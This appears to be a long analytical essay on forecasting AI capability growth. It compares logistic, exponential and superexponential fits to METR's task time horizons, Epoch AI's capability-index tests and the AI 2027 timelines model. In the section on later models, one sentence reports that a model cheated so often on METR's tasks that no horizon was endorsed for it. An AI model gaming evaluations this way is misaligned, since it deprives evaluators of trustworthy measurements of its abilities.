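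For longer tasks, the main unknown is how difficulty rises with task length. Nguyen and Fithian's data stop at tasks of about 30 hours, and they see no reason why the nearly straight relationship should continue beyond that. If most big projects are bundles of shorter tasks, as Cotra suggests, the difficulty curve could flatten again at several weeks of work. The horizon would then rise sharply even though ability was improving at the same rate as before, while a steeper stretch of the curve would make the horizon stall.

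One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the hours one person would need. A 2,000-hour project that ten people could finish in six weeks would then count as six weeks. If longer projects are easier to divide among people, growth that is superexponential when measured in one person's hours could be only exponential when measured in team time.

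## The claim that growth is already levelling off: a logistic fit and what followed

In Moss's analysis, four curves fitted METR's data about equally well, and one of them levels off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued that the levelling-off had already begun. A later version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, appeared at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. Its central claim is the same: the time horizon has already passed its inflection point, the moment when growth on a logistic curve begins to slow.

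### The fit

Ge and colleagues took METR's horizons for 15 models that led the field when they came out, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted the curve

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where h is the horizon in minutes, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set how steep the curve is and when it rises. The best fit put the inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper.

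The logistic curve's mean squared error was 27 squared minutes, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This means the logistic curve typically misses a model's horizon by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

The logistic curve's better fit is limited evidence of a plateau, because Ge and colleagues judged both curves on the same 15 models they used to fit the logistic one, and the logistic has an extra parameter. They acknowledge this, and describe their aim as showing that a plateau is plausible. They also call continued exponential growth plausible.

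### Minutes or doublings

The larger problem is that the errors are measured in minutes, so the few models with the longest horizons determine nearly all of the result. METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, where missing by a factor of two counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one.

A small example shows how much this matters, using simplified versions of the two curves and four of METR's original horizons. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 200 minutes, an inflection point on 6 June 2025 and an early growth rate of 0.8% a day. The exponential is at 73 minutes on that date and doubles every 200 days.

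| Model | METR's horizon (minutes) | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 1.9 | 9.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 56 | 61 | 51 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 | 124 | 91 |
| **Mean squared error in minutes** | | **71** | **570** |
| **Mean squared error in doublings** | | **5.6** | **0.13** |

When error is measured in minutes, the logistic curve fits better than the exponential by a factor of eight, and GPT-5 alone accounts for 99% of the exponential's error. The exponential fits better by a factor of about 40 when error is measured in doublings, because the logistic curve puts the first GPT-4 at 18 seconds instead of more than five minutes. It puts GPT-2 at about a tenth of a millisecond, an error too small to notice when measured in minutes.

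Doublings are a better unit than minutes here because METR's uncertainty in minutes grows with the horizon. The 95% interval on the original tasks runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for the first GPT-4 and from 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Least squares in minutes gives a 5-minute miss the same weight for both models, although it would be a large error for GPT-4 and a negligible one for Codex-Max. The bend that Ge and colleagues found is much smaller than the uncertainty in the horizons of the models that produce it.

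A logistic curve fitted to the logarithms still wouldn't fit worse than the exponential, but it would have a different ceiling. This probably explains why Ge and colleagues put the inflection point in the past, while METR's paper, as they describe it, put it far in the future.

### Two S-curves multiplied together

The paper's other model gives a reason to expect a plateau. It splits a model's ability into base ability, which comes from more data and larger models, and reasoning ability, which comes from the extra training given to reasoning models:

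h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Base ability (b) and reasoning (r) are both logistic functions of a model's release date, and r counts only for reasoning models. On this account, base ability was already flattening when reasoning arrived in late 2024 and became the source of growth. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. If no new source of growth appears after that, the horizon levels off.

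This two-component model has an error of 204, which is lower than METR's 340. But Ge and colleagues also tried a version in which b and r are exponentials, and its error was 2,875. With γ₂ close to zero, that version would match METR's single exponential almost perfectly, so its shape can't be the reason its error is eight times METR's. The difference comes from the fitting method, because they fitted the two-component versions to passes and failures on individual tasks but scored them on horizons in minutes. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, but I think these errors can't be used to rank the shapes at all.

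The paper also proves a theorem about stacked S-curves. It multiplies k logistic curves of equal steepness, with inflection points at times α, 2α and so on up to kα, where α is at least 2. The product has three phases:

- Before time 0, every component is still growing exponentially, and the product grows as e^(kx), where x is time.
- Between 0 and kα, it follows roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).
- After kα, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

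In the middle phase, the growth rate is about k − x/α, so it drops by 1 each time another component levels off. With three components and an initial doubling time of 4 months, the doubling time lengthens to 6 months when one component has levelled off and to 12 months when two have.

Stacked S-curves can look like fast growth for a long time and still end in a plateau, as the theorem was meant to show. But they don't give a constant doubling time, or a shrinking one like METR measured, from about 7 months to about 4. The fitted model avoids this limit because its reasoning term, 1 + γ₂r, starts at 1 and has no effect until reasoning becomes useful. The theorem doesn't cover components of this kind, which can speed up growth when they arrive.

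### What the next models did

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which falls on 6 June 2025 in this fit. The leading models on either side of that date were OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 94 minutes in April, and xAI's Grok 4, with 109 minutes in July. The curve must therefore have been near 100 minutes at the inflection point, so its ceiling is about 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours.

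Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data. METR published its horizon seven weeks before the paper appeared, but the model isn't among the 15 in the fit. Its horizon on the original tasks was 289 minutes, well above the curve's ceiling. The interval runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes, though, so this result alone could not refute the curve.

METR tested later models on its revised tasks, which raised o3's measured horizon by 29% and GPT-5's by 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55%, a generous allowance for this change, gives 5.2 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data file, lists six models released between November 2025 and April 2026. Five have horizons above 5.2 hours, and for two of them, Opus 4.6 and the early Claude Mythos Preview, the whole 95% interval is above 5.2 hours.

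Opus 4.6 only narrowly exceeds the raised ceiling, since its interval starts at 5.3 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the model's estimated horizon falls from 12 hours to 7.2 when public tasks, roughly 15% of the total, are excluded. Models might have seen these tasks in training, although Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Using other reasonable success curves lowers the 12-hour estimate by up to 35%. Either change alone leaves Opus 4.6 above the ceiling, but excluding public tasks and applying the full 35% reduction would lower its horizon to 4.7 hours.

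The result for Mythos Preview is less doubtful because its interval starts at 8.5 hours, and the 40 hours reported in November is about eight times the raised ceiling. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in June that METR would not endorse any horizon for it, but even with every such attempt counted as a failure, it scored 11.3 hours, which is also above the ceiling.

The two-component model held up only slightly longer. Its projection stayed close to METR's long-run exponential until about 3 July 2026, when the exponential reached roughly five hours. Both components were past their halfway points by then, so neither could double again. This put the model's ceiling below about 20 hours, half the figure in METR's November update.

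The 7-month doubling time also gave too low a forecast. For early February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, the simplified logistic curve above gives 175 minutes and the simplified exponential gives 170. The model scored about four times either figure. An exponential can fit that result with a shorter doubling time, but a logistic curve can fit it only with a much higher ceiling, which means the inflection point is no longer in the past.

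A plateau looked believable that winter to anyone who followed only OpenAI's models, because GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 5.9 hours in December and GPT-5.4 had one of 5.7 hours in March.

### Why a ceiling is hard to see from below

METR's general objection to such fits, given on its current page, is that when the data cover only the left side of an S-curve, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. Three readings are enough to show this. Suppose a horizon is 20 minutes at first and 55 minutes some months later. The table shows the ceiling of the logistic curve that passes exactly through those two readings and a third, taken after the same interval again.

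| Third reading | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 4.3 hours |
| 135 minutes | 8.8 hours |
| 150 minutes | 123 hours |
| 151.25 minutes | none (exact exponential) |

Changing one reading by 25% multiplies the ceiling by 29. METR's interval for GPT-5, from 68 to 281 minutes, is far wider than the range in the table.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why more careful fitting doesn't help. Early data contain a lot of information about the term that drives growth but almost no information about the term that slows it. In one of the paper's examples, growth is exactly exponential until the curve reaches half its ceiling, so even infinitely many perfect measurements before that point could not show whether the ceiling is low or high.

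They also describe a bias in practice, which is that fitted curves tend to place the inflection point close to the date of the forecast. In their simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point kept moving later as the forecast date did, until the real one arrived. A Covid-19 study published in July 2020 used a logistic model to predict a peak that October and about 14 million infections in total. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many infections.

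They advise treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, except when growth starts to slow early, in which case the estimate can be too high. They note that early estimates tend towards twice the current level. In November 2025, doubling METR's record would have given a ceiling of 5.8 hours, which Opus 4.6 passed within three months. Doubling the record after Mythos Preview would have given 35 hours, and the November 2026 figure is already higher.

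The same mathematics limits what the recent data can rule out. A logistic curve falls below its initial exponential by a fraction equal to its current level divided by its ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential, or 0.15 doublings. The gap reaches a full doubling, which is about the uncertainty in a single model's horizon, only at half the ceiling. If the true ceiling were 400 hours, a 40-hour horizon would be less than three weeks behind the exponential, which is too small a lag to detect.

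For a forecast, what matters is whether the ceiling lies above the threshold. Start from 40 hours in November 2026, with an underlying doubling time of 3.6 months:

| Ceiling | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None | July 2027 | summer 2028 |
| 400 hours | September 2027 | never |
| 200 hours | March 2028 | never |

A plateau would keep month-long tasks out of the 2027–2028 range only if it began below 167 hours or barely above it. It could rule out year-long tasks much more easily, since any ceiling below 2,000 hours would do so and most such ceilings would not show up in today's data. Moss had the same difficulty when fitting a hyperbola, in which growth accelerates towards infinity at a final date. The data hardly moved the estimate of that date from what Moss had assumed beforehand.

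### How long an unexplained trend should last

If forecasters can't locate the ceiling from the data, they need another basis for guessing when growth will end. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander says the best basis is understanding the process. For example, an engineer could have worked out roughly how fast each type of aircraft engine can go. For a process that nobody understands, Alexander falls back on Lindy's law, the rule that a thing will probably last about as long again as it already has.

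The intuition is that an observer is unlikely to arrive just before the end. If a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to erupt in the next hour. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, it wouldn't be. With A for the trend's present age, the rule gives

chance of lasting at least t more years = A / (A + t)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so A was 7 years in 2026. The trend then has an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two. (The essay also calls seven years the average, but the average under this formula is infinite. Seven is the median.)

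The answer depends heavily on the choice of A. Forecasts of year-long tasks by 2028 need the faster pace that began around 2024, which was a little over two years old when Alexander wrote. The rule gives that pace a nearly 50% chance of ending within two years. It doesn't predict the direction of the change, and the last change in METR's trend was an acceleration.

Physicists and statisticians call the formula Gott's rule, after the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who derived it by assuming that we observe a thing at no special moment in its life. Caves argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that both usual derivations are flawed and that "nothing licenses indiscriminate use" of the rule. Gott's assumption is doubtful here anyway. People argue about METR's chart now because the line recently reached levels that matter to them, so the moment of observation is hardly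 random. They also know a fair amount about the process, including chip supply, spending and the length of training runs.

Alexander's historical examples have a selection problem too. The essay lists forecasters who predicted a levelling-off too early, including the United Nations on falling birth rates and energy analysts on solar power. A fair test would use trends chosen without knowing how each turned out, and these would include the growth in training compute that OpenAI reported in 2018. That trend was about six years old, so under Lindy's law it had a 25% chance of ending within two years, and it ended almost immediately.

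The argument is a good enough reply to anyone who is sure that growth is about to stop. It supports a modest default assumption that the trend will continue, but not a number as precise as 22%.

### What remains of the case for a plateau

The fitted dates were wrong, but that doesn't refute the idea behind the two-component model. If AI improves through a series of techniques, each of which eventually stops producing gains, extending METR's line means predicting that new techniques will keep arriving in time. Ge and colleagues say there is no guarantee of that, and they leave estimating the odds to people who know the field.

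Alexander's own example of air speed shows how such a series can end. Jets replaced propellers, and each type of engine improved until it reached its limits. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next step. Someone extending the curve in the 1960s would have been wrong, even though speeds had risen again after every earlier plateau.

The most specific version of this worry for AI is that the boost from reinforcement learning will fade in 2026 or 2027, an argument made in *METR Time Horizons* among other places. The argument includes a reason why this particular component of progress would run out, which a curve fitted to 15 horizons can't provide.

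The breakthrough hypothesis is hard to test after the fact. The horizon kept doubling through November 2026. If no advance on the scale of reasoning arrived during that time, the continued doubling counts against the hypothesis, because growth should have been slowing. If one did arrive, the hypothesis survives, but it is then compatible with the growth it seemed to rule out. To tell which case holds, someone would have to define a breakthrough in advance, without looking at the curve. The conference version of the paper calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts, and these should be applied to its own hypothesis as much as to METR's exponential.

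## Epoch AI's test of eight growth curves on four measures

Ge and colleagues scored their logistic curve on the same 15 models they had fitted it to. A harder test is to fit a curve only to early models and then check how well it predicts later ones. Epoch AI did this with eight curves and four measures of AI ability in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026. Progress had clearly sped up since 2023 on three of the measures. But several curves predicted the later models about equally well, so the test did not show which growth law AI progress follows.

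### How the index works

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) worked out the formula that the ECI uses to combine many benchmarks. A model's expected score depends on α(C − D), where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. The simplest item-response model gives every question the same α (Columbia Public Health, *Item Response Theory*), but the ECI lets α vary between benchmarks.

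Suppose two benchmarks both have an α of 1, and one model scores 88% on the first and 27% on the second. The formula puts the model 2 units above the first benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the second's, so the second benchmark is 3 units harder. Another model was tested only on the second benchmark and scored 50%. It must be 3 units above the first benchmark's difficulty, so it should score about 95% there.

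Ho and colleagues estimated the abilities of 179 models and the difficulties of 38 benchmarks together. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, so they had to choose a zero point. They used the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older and fairly easy test. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force ability to rise in a straight line over time.

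### Why a straight line on the index can mean exponential growth in hours

METR's formula for an agent's chance of success has the same shape if we write it with logarithms:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The logarithm of the horizon, h, replaces ability, and the logarithm of human time, t, replaces difficulty. A steady yearly gain in ability therefore means exponential growth in the horizon.

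Ho and colleagues tested whether their own ability scores also track the logarithm of METR's horizon. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both and checked it on the rest, with an R² of 0.85. In minutes, the result was

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

One doubling of the horizon therefore takes ln 2 ÷ 3.69, or 0.19 units of ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on this scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so a doubling equals about 4.5 ECI points, close to Epoch AI's rule of thumb of five.

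The best model's ability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). At that rate, the horizon grows 7.6-fold each year, doubling every 4.1 months. A gentle straight line on a chart of ability can therefore produce a very aggressive forecast of the horizon. Extending the line for three years adds nearly nine doublings, and Ho and colleagues forecast a horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028 (95% interval 2.6 to 30 weeks).

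### The four measures

Epoch AI applied its curves to:

- **The ECI**, with GPT-3.5 added to extend the record back to March 2022.
- **The natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon**, from the January 2026 version of the task suite.
- **A mathematics index**, built from single questions in several collections, including FrontierMath and practice papers for a school competition. Every question has its own difficulty and α.
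- **An index based on WeirdML V2**, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

Some WeirdML tasks allow lucky guesses, and on others no program can reach 100%. The index corrects for both by subtracting the guessing rate from the raw score and dividing by the difference between the highest possible score and the guessing rate. With a guessing rate of 25% and a highest possible score of 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%.

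### The eight curves

In the table, y is a model's score on one of the measures and t is the number of years since the first model. The last column applies when y is the logarithm of the time horizon.

| Curve | Formula | Meaning for the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | exponential, constant doubling time |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | two exponentials, with a possible jump between them |
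| Piecewise linear | one line, or two that meet at a bend | one exponential, or a switch to another |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c · ln t) | doubling time shrinks slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | doublings per year rise by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | doubling time shrinks at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | double exponential |
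| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | infinite at t₀ |

The first curve, the straight line, corresponds to a constant doubling time. The curve called "exponential" is an exponential in the logarithm of the horizon, so the horizon itself grows double-exponentially and its doubling time halves at regular intervals. If the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4 in two years, it would reach 2 months two years later. The
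 claim that "an exponential fits METR's data" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says whether the curve was fitted to hours or to the logarithm of hours.

The list has no logistic curve. Epoch AI also required the log-augmented, quadratic, power-law and exponential curves to bend upwards, so only the two curves made of separate lines could represent a slowdown. The test compares steady growth with faster growth, and it provides little evidence about a plateau that might begin later.

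### How cross-validation works

Cross-validation, which scores curves on held-back data, keeps a flexible curve from winning just because it fits noise. Epoch AI used an expanding window, which imitates a forecaster who updates after every release:

1. Fit the curve to the earliest models only.
2. Predict the scores of later models and record the errors.
3. Add the next model to the fit and repeat.

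In a small invented example, seven record-setting models are released three months apart and score 100, 103, 105, 109, 112, 114 and 118. Each forecast covers the next six months, which include two models, or one if only one remains. The error is the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the forecast and actual scores.

| Models in the fit | Actual scores | Line predicts | Quadratic predicts | Line's error | Quadratic's error |
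|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 | 112, 114 | 111.5, 114.4 | 112.8, 117.2 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| First 5 | 114, 118 | 114.8, 117.8 | 115.8, 119.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| First 6 | 118 | 117.3 | 117.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The quadratic fits the first four scores better than the line does, but it overshoots because a small wobble in those scores makes it curve upwards. By the third row, the best-fitting quadratic would bend slightly downwards, which Epoch AI's rules don't allow, so it becomes the line. The line predicts better overall, with an average error of 0.6 points compared with 1.6 for the quadratic.

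In the real test, the first window ended in January 2024 for METR's horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI measured errors for the next model alone and for models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main period in advance, so it could not pick whichever period gave the neatest result.

### Checking the ranking

The choice of models can affect the result, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. The first kept only models that beat every earlier score. The second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The third recorded the best score available on each day, and the fourth did the same but drew a sloping line between records, so that a burst of small releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions held for all four.

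Epoch AI also reran the comparison with one model removed at a time or, for the daily data, with a tenth of the days removed. If a curve beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns, it joined the set of best-performing curves. This standard is generous because, with 17 models, each rerun makes up 6% of the total, so a curve qualifies if removing just one model puts it ahead of the overall winner. Epoch AI describes the method as approximate, not as a formal significance test.

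### Three measures sped up and one did not

The reasoning split did best across the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast. But on any one of these measures, some of the other faster-than-linear curves also did well, and Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

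The single straight line since 2023 clearly performs worst on those three measures. The best-performing curve is still exponential in hours, with a shorter doubling time than before. Some of the curves that perform nearly as well have doubling times that are still shrinking.

On WeirdML, the single straight line did best. That may be because developers haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on tasks that, like WeirdML's, allow few attempts and no tools. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

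### A jump in September 2024 or a bend in April?

Epoch AI's earlier *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data to December 2025, dated the change to before the first reasoning models. It fitted two connected lines to the ECI scores of 17 record-setting models. The scores rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the date of the bend ran from March 2023 to 19 August 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024.

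The two results conflict less than they seem to. The earlier analysis required its lines to meet, so it couldn't represent a jump. In Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, the jump is 4.7 points, about one doubling of the horizon, and growth is 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. If extended, those two lines cross in early February 2024. A fit that requires the lines to meet would therefore tend to bend in early 2024, even if the real change was a jump in September 2024.

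The non-reasoning models themselves suggest that something changed earlier. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored only 126.5 almost a year later. GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI also counts as non-reasoning, reached 137.6 in February 2025. That is 11 points in one year, not far below the pace of the reasoning models. The 6-point average hides a flat year followed by a fast one. (GPT-4's score is uncertain by about 5 points either way, so the flat year may be partly an illusion.)

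Epoch AI acknowledges that the division is imprecise. "Reasoning model" is shorthand for three changes developers made over the same few months: they expanded reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power for each answer and trained them to write out their reasoning.

A forecaster working on the ECI in June 2024 also could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because none existed yet. Cross-validation fits each curve without the later scores, but the people who choose which curves to try have already seen them. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. A line fitted today could miss the next break in the trend in the same way.

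Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test software that searches for breaks without such a label. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. On the real data, it found a 1.95-fold speed-up in April 2024, just short of the researchers' twofold threshold for a detection.

### Could the benchmarks have produced the speed-up?

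Lewis offers a different explanation in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. From 2024, researchers published many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills at which reasoning models are strongest. These benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times more sharply than older benchmarks do. If the index came to depend more on those skills just as AI developers began training for them, the line would turn upwards even if broader ability did not.

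METR's suite similarly switches from very short software actions to longer tasks, and scores began to rise faster near that point. WeirdML, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, shows no such change in pace. Lewis considers the evidence far from conclusive. The α in the ECI formula already allows for benchmarks that separate models more sharply, so the explanation requires something more, such as success curves of different shapes or a change in the skills the index measures.

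The argument does make the agreement between the three measures weaker evidence. If they share a distortion, they can't confirm each other, and the mathematics index overlaps with the ECI anyway. The argument matters less to someone extending the trend since late 2024, who needs only the recent slope and a benchmark mix that doesn't change again.

### What the measures leave out

Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much outside programming and mathematics, where the three measures that sped up are concentrated.

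Even within these fields, a single number doesn't reflect large differences. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that uses images. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. That 6-point gap equals about five months of progress at the current pace. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

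### The trend since April 2026

In September, Epoch AI refitted the reasoning line using 13 record-setting models, the latest being Claude Fable 5 from June. By late August, the line had reached 165, but no model in the data had beaten Fable 5's score of 162.5. By late October, the leading models had caught up with the line, which was then at 167, with a 90% interval from 164 to 173. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon at 166, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

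This is a real but small out-of-sample success for the straight line. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds results and recalculates the index. Lee's article gives Fable 5.1 a score of 164, two points lower than Mantell and Stewart's figure, a difference equal to more than seven weeks of progress.

Adding a quadratic term, ct², to the straight line through the 13 scores also directly tests whether the doubling time is shrinking. The fit gives c = 1.3 points per year squared, with a standard error of 1.2. The best estimate is a gentle acceleration, but c is only about one standard error from zero. The table shows extrapolations of the straight line, the best-fitting quadratic and the quadratics at the two ends of the 95% interval for c.

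| Curve | Points a year, September 2024 | Points a year, June 2026 | Best ECI score, December 2026 | Best ECI score, June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest c (−1.5) | 17 | 12 | 167 | 179 |
| Straight line | 14 | 14 | 169 | 190 |
| Best-fitting c (1.3) | 12 | 16 | 171 | 201 |
| Highest c (4.1) | 7 | 21 | 175 | 222 |

All four predictions for December 2026 fall within the straight line's 90% interval of 165 to 175, so a contest scored six months ahead would barely distinguish these curves. By June 2028, the best-fitting quadratic is 10 points above the straight line. Five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so a 10-point gap means a time horizon four times as long.

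## AI 2027 and its successors: forecasts that assumed a shrinking doubling time

Epoch AI's data fit a constant doubling time about as well as a gently shrinking one, but the best-known forecast for 2027 relied heavily on a shrinking one. That forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), described month by month how a fictional American company might automate its programming by March 2027 and within about another year build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every mental task.

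In a note added to AI 2027 that November, Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median for automated programming was 2028, and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2030.

### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

The date came with a simulation, described in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch, 2025), that centers on a milestone called the superhuman coder. A company reaches this milestone when it can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers on 5% of its computing power, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

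The simpler of their two methods extends the trend in METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The ranges in the table are 80% intervals, and a year means 2,000 working hours.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in early 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon required | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| First doubling | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
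| Chance that the doubling time stays constant | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |

The 4.5-month doubling time is a judgement based on METR's 7-month trend and the faster trends it found for 2024 and on SWE-bench Verified. Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would need to handle about six months of real work. He set the requirement at 10 years on METR's tasks because they are easier than a company's own.

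The simulation then adds about 4 months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts 1.2 months because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release. With Lifland's inputs, the median date was August 2027.

Lifland put more trust in the other method, which starts from a high score on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, and adds time for each remaining gap between that benchmark and real work. Its median forecast was December 2028. It includes a time-horizon step with the same three growth assumptions, so its forecast also depends on whether doublings get shorter.

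### Why the curve reaches infinity

Let T be the length of the first doubling and r the length of each doubling as a fraction of the one before. The total time for all doublings is

S = T + rT + r²T + r³T + …

Multiplying by r gives the same series without its first term, so S − rS = T, and therefore

S = T ÷ (1 − r)

If the first doubling takes T = 4.5 months and each later doubling takes r = 0.9 times as long as the one before, the doubling times sum to 45 months. A horizon that starts growing on this schedule in April 2025 therefore reaches infinity in January 2029.

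| Doublings | 80% horizon | Months elapsed | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 | 4.5 months |
| 5 | 8 hours | 18.4 | 2.7 months |
| 10 | 256 hours | 29.3 | 1.6 months |
| 20 | 131 years | 39.5 | 17 days |
| 40 | 137 million years | 44.3 | 2 days |

After t months, the horizon is 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58), which is a hyperbola. The formula gives meaningless results for dates after January 2029, and when the blogger titotal entered 2030, he got a complex number. The simulation never reaches those dates because it stops extending the curve once the horizon reaches the required length.

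### The speed-up from AI-assisted research

In the simulation, AI also speeds up AI research, whichever growth assumption applies. Lifland and Jurkovic attribute half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. In Lifland's version, AI speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Growth in computing power doesn't speed up, so overall progress rises from 1.05 to 4.75 times its 2024 rate.

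The "exponential" case is therefore faster than exponential in calendar time. A doubling that would take 4.5 months at the 2024 rate takes 4.3 months at the start and less than one month at the end.

A simplified calculation with Lifland's median inputs shows how much each assumption contributes. Going from 15 minutes to 10 years takes 16.3 doublings.

| Doubling time at the 2024 rate of progress | Without AI-assisted research | With AI-assisted research |
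|---|---|---|
| Constant 4.5 months | summer 2031 | summer 2028 |
| 4.5 months, then 10% shorter each time | summer 2028 | December 2026 |

Each assumption alone brings the date forward by three years. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, already much faster than METR's long-run trend, a superhuman coder would not have arrived before the 2030s at Lifland's threshold. The forecast date would have been early 2029 at Jurkovic's lower threshold.

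### Why longer tasks might need few new skills

Lifland and Jurkovic expected shorter doublings for two main reasons. METR's trend had sped up in 2024, though they noted that this rested on few data points. They also thought that for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks is smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. If each doubling takes 90% as much progress as the one before (r = 0.9), the later step takes a bit over 60% as much progress as the earlier one.

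Lifland developed this second argument in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). Someone doing a long project divides it into parts, tries one, checks whether it worked, and then moves on, tries again or changes the plan, using the same few skills each time. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, which has to be learned topic by topic, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires better planning and error correction, which help with every part of every long task.

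titotal, a computational physicist, doubted this in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). An amateur can often do a week's job by following tutorials and copying code, while a year's job needs someone with years of experience. Language models learn from huge numbers of examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

The other argument, from METR, is that AI able to do whatever people can would have an infinite horizon, which no constant doubling time can reach. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic weren't sure the argument worked, since people also fail more often at longer tasks. By December, Lifland accepted it. Lifland also thought 45% had been too low a weight for superexponential growth, and gave it about 90% in episode 50 of AXRP (2026).

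I find the argument fairly convincing about the long run, but it doesn't establish a date. The horizon could double at a constant rate until it reaches several working years, and rise sharply only after that. Lifland thinks such a sudden change is unlikely, but he told AXRP that the method's two biggest limitations are the difficulty of choosing the curve's shape and the wide disagreement about how capable a superhuman coder must be.

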